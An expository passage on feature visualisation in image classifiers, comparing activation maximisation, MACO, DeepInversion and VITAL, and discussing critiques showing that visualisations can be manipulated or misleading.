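The second row is the most likely outcome in a network with many redundant filters. Adding the filters most correlated with the chosen set and repeating the ablation would show whether redundancy is the reason. In the third row, one can keep the chosen filters' original activations and remove all others, as in the experiment with black widows. If the network still recognises the category, the chosen filters were sufficient, and the match failed because the Gram matrix had discarded the arrangement of their activations.

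## Visualising filters by matching real activation distributions

The restricted Gram loss gives chosen filters the statistics they have in a photograph. Feature visualisation creates images to show what a filter or category output responds to. Most methods search only for the image that activates it most, and the results are often hard to recognise. Newer methods therefore match statistics of real photographs, but this makes it harder to tell how much of the image comes from the network.

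### Activation maximisation

Let $s(x)$ be the quantity to visualise, for example a filter's average activation or a category's score. Activation maximisation starts from noise and changes the pixels to increase

$$s(x) - \lambda R(x),$$

where $R$ penalises unnatural images, for instance those with large differences between neighbouring pixels. Without a penalty, the result is usually fine-grained noise.

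Even with a penalty, the images tend to repeat the same pattern many times, because each copy raises the average. Suppose an image has four positions, and a filter has an activation of 8 wherever there is an eye and 0 elsewhere. An image with one eye has an average activation of 2, and an image with an eye at every position has an average of 8. The search therefore favours the second image, although no animal looks like that.

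*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general reason why the images look unnatural. The search finds the peak of a probability distribution proportional to $\exp(s(x) - \lambda R(x))$, and in high dimensions the peak can be very unlike a typical sample. For example, suppose each of the 150,528 colour values in an image is an independent standard normal number. The most probable image is then uniform grey, with length 0, but almost every sample has a length close to $\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388$ and looks like noise.

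Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) improved the images by representing them as sums of waves and favouring low frequencies over high ones. They also shifted, rotated and rescaled the image during the search, so that the pattern had to keep activating the filter despite these changes. This approach, often called the Fourier method, works on VGG but less well on newer networks. Other researchers restrict the search to images that a generative model can produce. Those images look realistic, but it is unclear which details come from the classifier and which from the generative model.

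### MACO and DeepInversion

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, compared the waves in Fourier visualisations of a vision transformer with those in ImageNet photographs. The visualisations had much more energy in the fine waves. Their method, MACO, prevents this by fixing the strength of every wave. Each wave has a magnitude $r$ (its strength) and a phase $\varphi$ (its position), so the image is

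$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}),$$

where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ adds up the waves. MACO sets $r$ to the average over many photographs and optimises only $\varphi$. The choice makes sense because people recognise objects mainly from phase.

Fixing the magnitudes is equivalent to fixing the sum of products of pairs of pixels separated by each distance and direction (if the image wraps around at the edges). MACO therefore controls pairwise pixel statistics, like those in Julesz's conjecture, but not the activations. It rules out perfectly regular repetition, because the average photograph has some energy at every frequency, whereas a regular row of pixels such as $(1,0,1,0)$ has wave magnitudes $(2,0,2,0)$. Irregularly spaced copies are still possible, and MACO may make them more likely, because it optimises the activation on random crops that cover about a quarter of the image on average,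 and a pattern has to appear in many places to be in most crops.

Fel and colleagues tested whether the images help people predict a network's behaviour. They showed 174 participants two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and asked which copy would activate an output unit more. Participants who had seen MACO images did better than those who had seen Fourier images, and the Fourier images gave no significant advantage over no images. But Fel and colleagues caution that realistic images do not necessarily explain a network, and that an image may need to depart from natural statistics to reveal a misleading feature that the network relies on.

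DeepInversion, by Yin and colleagues (2020), matches statistics inside the network instead. Batch normalisation layers store each filter's mean $\mu_l$ and variance $\sigma_l^2$ over the training images. DeepInversion optimises a batch of images towards a category while penalising

$$\sum_l \|\hat\mu_l - \mu_l\| + \|\hat\sigma_l^2 - \sigma_l^2\|,$$

where $\hat\mu_l$ and $\hat\sigma_l^2$ are the mean and variance over the synthetic batch. It needs no photographs, but only works on networks with batch normalisation.

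The stored statistics are computed over all categories together. If a stripe filter averages 1 over the training set but 6 on zebras, the penalty discourages a batch of realistic zebras. This could explain some of the irrelevant backgrounds and odd colours in DeepInversion images. A single image also cannot reproduce the variety of the whole training set. When the *VITAL* team reduced the batch from 64 images to one, CLIP recognised the category of only 4.7% of the images, down from 29.9%.

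### How VITAL works

VITAL, by Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), uses photographs related to the target and matches whole distributions of activations. To visualise a category, it follows these steps:

1. Choose 50 random training photographs of the category as references.
2. Run them through the network. For each filter in the chosen layers, sort the activations over all positions in each photograph, then average the sorted lists rank by rank.
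3. Start from noise and use sort matching to bring each filter's activations close to its average list. Mild penalties on pixel values and on differences between neighbouring pixels reduce the remaining noise.
4. Make the parts of the image that had little influence on the search transparent.

Step 1 for a filter inside the network is to cut training photographs into patches and keep the 50 that activate the filter most, with at most one patch per photograph.

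Matching sorted lists discourages repetition. If the eye filter's average list is $(0,0,0,8)$, the loss (mean squared difference) is 0 for an image with one eye and 48 for an image with an eye at every position.

However, averaging the lists makes the image a blend of the references rather than a typical example. If one reference has the list $(0,0,0,8)$ and another has no eye, with $(0,0,0,0)$, the average is $(0,0,0,4)$, a half-strength eye that is in neither photograph. For categories with several distinct appearances, the team also clustered the photographs and made an image from each cluster.

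Sort matching ignores spatial arrangement, and Görgün and colleagues report failures consistent with this. People found the visualisations of ambulances and vacuum cleaners hard to identify, and a Persian cat had an unrealistic structure. Early layers mainly contributed colour and texture, while later layers added more of the object's shape but also more fine-grained noise.

### Weighting activations by relevance

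The image patches that activate a filter most strongly can share content that the filter doesn't respond to. Photographs of beaks often contain grass, so matching all activations would add grass to the visualisation of a beak filter. VITAL avoids this by multiplying each activation by a relevance score before sorting.

The scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts at the target and passes its activation back through the network. In its simplest form, each earlier activation $a_i$ gets a share in proportion to its contribution:

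$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\,R_j,$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight from filter $i$ to filter $j$ in the next layer.

VITAL illustrates this with a ResNet-50 filter that responds to ears. Two filters in an earlier block are strongly active on the same photograph, one on the ears and the other on the background, but only the first is relevant to the ear filter. Suppose their activations are 4 and 5, and their weights into the ear filter are 1 and 0. The ear filter's activation is then 4, all of which LRP assigns to the first filter. The products of activation and relevance are $4 \times 4 = 16$ and $5 \times 0 = 0$. An unweighted loss would require a synthetic image to reproduce the background activation of 5, but after weighting the background filter adds nothing to the loss, so the visualisation shows the ear without the background.

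An irrelevant filter has a product of zero however active it is, so the weighting does not actively remove the background. The pixel penalties and the transparency map have to suppress whatever background remains. The result also depends on LRP correctly identifying what is relevant.

VITAL leaves out the weighting by default for categories. When the team added it for the category "agaric", the image showed mainly the mushroom's cap and lost the stem. They describe this as a trade-off between an image people understand and one that is faithful to the network's reasoning. The default category images can therefore include features typical of the photographs that the network does not use to choose the category.

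### Recognition by networks and people

Görgün and colleagues used each method to make three images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The table gives the results for ResNet-50. CLIP matched each image to one of the category names without any training on these images.

| Images | ResNet-50 assigns the category | CLIP's first choice is correct | Correct category in CLIP's top five | FID (lower is better) |
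|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | – | 69.11% | 92.23% | – |
| VITAL | 99.90% | 66.62% | 92.56% | 58.79 |
| DeepInversion | 100.00% | 29.90% | 55.20% | 35.76 |
| MACO | 29.43% | 12.87% | 29.73% | 360.74 |
| Fourier | 21.30% | 6.73% | 18.27% | 422.44 |

The CLIP scores are the most informative because CLIP played no part in making the images. VITAL's images score close to real photographs and far above those from the other methods. On one vision transformer, they score higher than photographs (68.2%, compared with 64.8%). But high CLIP scores do not mean the images are as realistic as photographs, since an image that exaggerates a category's typical features can be easier to name.

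The 99.9% follows almost directly from the method. Sorting does not change a filter's average activation, so if VITAL matches the last convolutional layer exactly, each filter's average equals its average over the $m$ references. ResNet-50 computes its category scores from these averages with a linear formula, so

$$s(\hat x) = W\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{r=1}^m \bar x_r\Big) + b = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{r=1}^m s(x_r),$$

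where $\bar x_r$ contains the filter averages for reference $r$. The synthetic image gets the references' average scores, and these will nearly always favour the right category. The high accuracy confirms that the optimisation worked, but it is not independent evidence that the image captures what the network has learned.

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) has the same problem. It compares the means and covariances of activations in two sets of images, and here it uses the same layer of filter averages that VITAL matches indirectly. The team acknowledge that FID aligns with their objective. FID is also a poor guide to recognisability in this comparison, because DeepInversion has the best FID but less than half of VITAL's CLIP score.

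MACO's low scores should also be treated with some caution. Fel and colleagues reported that six other classifiers recognised 82% to 97% of the MACO images they made for a different version of ResNet. In the VITAL comparison, the network the images were made for recognised only 29% of them. The networks and settings differ, but the large gap suggests that MACO's performance depends heavily on how it is run.

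In the main user study, 58 participants rated how well category images matched a word, rated how well filter images matched the filter's reference patches, and described other images in their own words. VITAL did best in all three parts. A language model measured how close each description was to the category name, and VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than the other methods'. The descriptions are the most convincing part because participants did not know the answer in advance. VITAL had an advantage in the filter ratings because it used the photographs that activate the filter most to make its images.

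A smaller study with 42 participants used the same kind of prediction task as Fel and colleagues. For filters inside the network, participants were right 95.2% of the time with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with the Fourier method. If each participant answered three questions, VITAL's lead over MACO is eight answers out of 126, which could be chance. A useful control would be to show another group the reference patches alone. Fel and colleagues cite earlier research in which photographs helped people more than feature visualisations did, so the patches might work as well as the images VITAL makes from them.

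### The influence of the reference photographs

VITAL's images may be recognisable because the references are photographs of recognisable things. The team tested this dependence by adding photographs from other categories to the reference set:

| Photographs added from other categories | CLIP's first choice is correct | ResNet-50 assigns the category | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.62% | 99.90% | 58.79 |
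| 5 | 61.03% | 99.97% | 72.73 |
| 10 | 56.20% | 99.83% | 86.73 |
| 20 | 47.30% | 99.93% | 113.30 |

Görgün and colleagues stress that the images remain more stable than those from earlier methods. However, the network did not change in this test, so the drop in CLIP's accuracy comes entirely from the references. ResNet-50's accuracy stays the same because a minority of unrelated photographs rarely changes which category has the highest average score.

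With reference photographs from the test set, VITAL had a CLIP score of 61.6%, so it doesn't need photographs that the network was trained on. But this result doesn't separate the network's contribution from that of the photographs. Running the same synthesis with an untrained network could separate them, and texture synthesis needs the same control.

### Zebra, dog and pineapple

To study how ResNet-50 recognises a category, the team used LRP to find the three most relevant filters in the last hidden layer and visualised each one with VITAL. They did this for three categories:

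- For zebra, the images showed stripes and the texture of the fur.
- For a dog breed, they showed legs, ears and fur of a particular colour. The team suggest that colour helps the network distinguish ImageNet's many breeds.
- For pineapple, some of the filters seemed to respond to groups of fruit. Many training photographs show pineapples in groups, and the team take this as a sign of overfitting.

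In each of these analyses, the evidence that a filter matters for the category comes from LRP, and the image only helps people describe what the filter responds to. If LRP selected the wrong filters, VITAL could still produce clear images of them. Ablating the three filters would test whether the network depends on them.

The descriptions can also be too narrow, because some filters respond to unrelated things. The team found one filter that was active on both burritos and dogs' bodies, and another that was active on submarines, lotion bottles and a kind of bird. To separate these responses, they clustered the patches that activated a filter most strongly and made one image per cluster. With a single set of references, one could easily miss that a "stripe" filter also responds to something else.

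The pineapple images make overfitting plausible but cannot confirm it. A filter that detects groups of fruit may also help on new photographs if they show pineapples in groups. One could measure the network's accuracy on single pineapples and on groups, with and without the filter. If accuracy was lower on single pineapples, and removing the filter changed accuracy only on groups, the network would depend on the grouping.

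### The reliability critique

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) raise three objections to activation maximisation. They argue that people should not take its images as a reliable account of how a network works, though they do not consider the method a dead end.

**Someone can manipulate the images.** Geirhos and colleagues built a circuit into a network that makes a unit $A$ behave like one unit, $F$, on photographs and like another, $D$, during visualisation. A small classifier outputs $e = 1$ for photographs and $e = 0$ for synthetic images, and with a large constant $k$, the circuit works like this:

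$$A = \max(0,\,F - k(1-e)) + \max(0,\,D - ke).$$

The second term is zero on photographs, so $A = F$, and the first term is zero on synthetic images, so $A = D$. The classifier was right 99.5% of the time, and the network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The team could make the visualisation show any picture, such as the Mona Lisa, by choosing $D$.

A second trick, which needs no classifier, adds a component that becomes active only when a unit's activation is higher than on any photograph, as often happens in activation maximisation. With this component, all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 had nearly identical visualisations, while the network's accuracy did not change.

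**Synthetic images can activate the same output as photographs through different filters.** In an unmodified Inception-V1 classifier, Geirhos and colleagues compared activations for photographs and visualisations of the same category. They scaled the similarity so that 1 is typical of two photographs from the same category and 0 is typical of two from different categories. The similarity was around 0 in the first two thirds of the layers and rose only towards the end. A visualisation of a crocodile can therefore activate the crocodile output through early and middle filters that photographs of crocodiles do not particularly activate.

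The team also found filters that were not active on any ImageNet training photograph, including 156 in a ResNet-50. These filters' visualisations still looked like those of any other filter.

Even knowing exactly which images activate a unit most and least does not, in general, let us predict its activation on other images. Suppose two functions both keep rising from 0 to 1 as their input goes from 0 to 1, but one reaches 0.99 at an input of 0.01 and the other is still at 0.01 at an input of 0.99. They have the same minimum and maximum at the same inputs, but at an input of 0.5 one is almost 1 and the other almost 0. Someone who knows only the extremes can do no better than guess 0.5 for both.

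Geirhos and colleagues prove similar results for neural networks in general and for several simpler kinds of function. These worst-case results show that some function would defeat any method of prediction, not that people predict trained networks badly. Participants who saw MACO images predicted better than those who saw none.

### What distribution matching answers

VITAL should resist the second trick, because it matches the activations filters have on photographs instead of maximising them, and the hidden component stays inactive at those levels. It is harder to tell whether VITAL resists the classifier-based circuit. Its targets reflect the unit's normal behaviour on photographs, but the search starts from noise and the resulting images still look different from photographs, so someone could train the classifier to detect them. The references also allow a new kind of manipulation, because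 a developer who supplies them could leave out photographs that reveal an unwanted feature.

Filters that are never active are less of a problem. If the patches behave like the full photographs, VITAL's search for such a filter's strongest patches would find an activation of zero in every patch.

VITAL addresses the objection about different paths most directly, since it matches activations in several layers. But sort matching does not control which filters are active together, so the paths could still differ. Repeating the test of Geirhos and colleagues on VITAL images would help show whether they do, especially in layers not matched during optimisation and with photographs outside the reference set. Comparing both averages and individual positions would help show whether any remaining difference comes only from the objects' arrangement.

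The evidence so far comes from a related method. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a photograph $x_0$ and looks for an image that increases

$$s(x) - \lambda\|h(x) - h(x_0)\|,$$

where $h$ contains the activations of an early layer. Its images followed paths that were more similar to those of photographs in the same category than the photographs' paths were to each other. Ordinary feature visualisations again did poorly. This supports the idea that keeping activations close to natural ones helps, although starting from a photograph and penalising changes in activations both favour a good result on this test. Accentuating a feature can also add things that weren't in the photograph. When the team increased the "school bus" score for a photograph of an iguana, the image acquired features of a bus that the network had not detected in the original.

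The distributional study from 2026 does not fill this gap. Zhou, Luo and colleagues classify VITAL as a form of activation maximisation, but their experiments include MACO and not VITAL. Their own method uses a diffusion model to draw samples from

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\exp(\beta s(x)),$$

where $p$ is the distribution of natural images and $\beta$ sets how strongly to favour the feature. On 100 features of the vision network DINOv3, human raters gave the samples an average of 2.92 out of 4 for interpretability, compared with 1.92 for MACO. But the team warn that a preference for natural images can hide unnatural patterns that the network actually uses. The same concern applies to VITAL. If a classifier responds to a faint texture that people barely notice, an image that matches ordinary photographs may look convincing without making that texture visible.

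Distribution matching does not remove the limits on predicting a filter's response. The theorems concern an image that maximises activation, which VITAL does not look for, but a few typical images also do not determine how the filter responds to other inputs. Measuring how well people can predict those responses requires testing them on new photographs, including some unlike the references.
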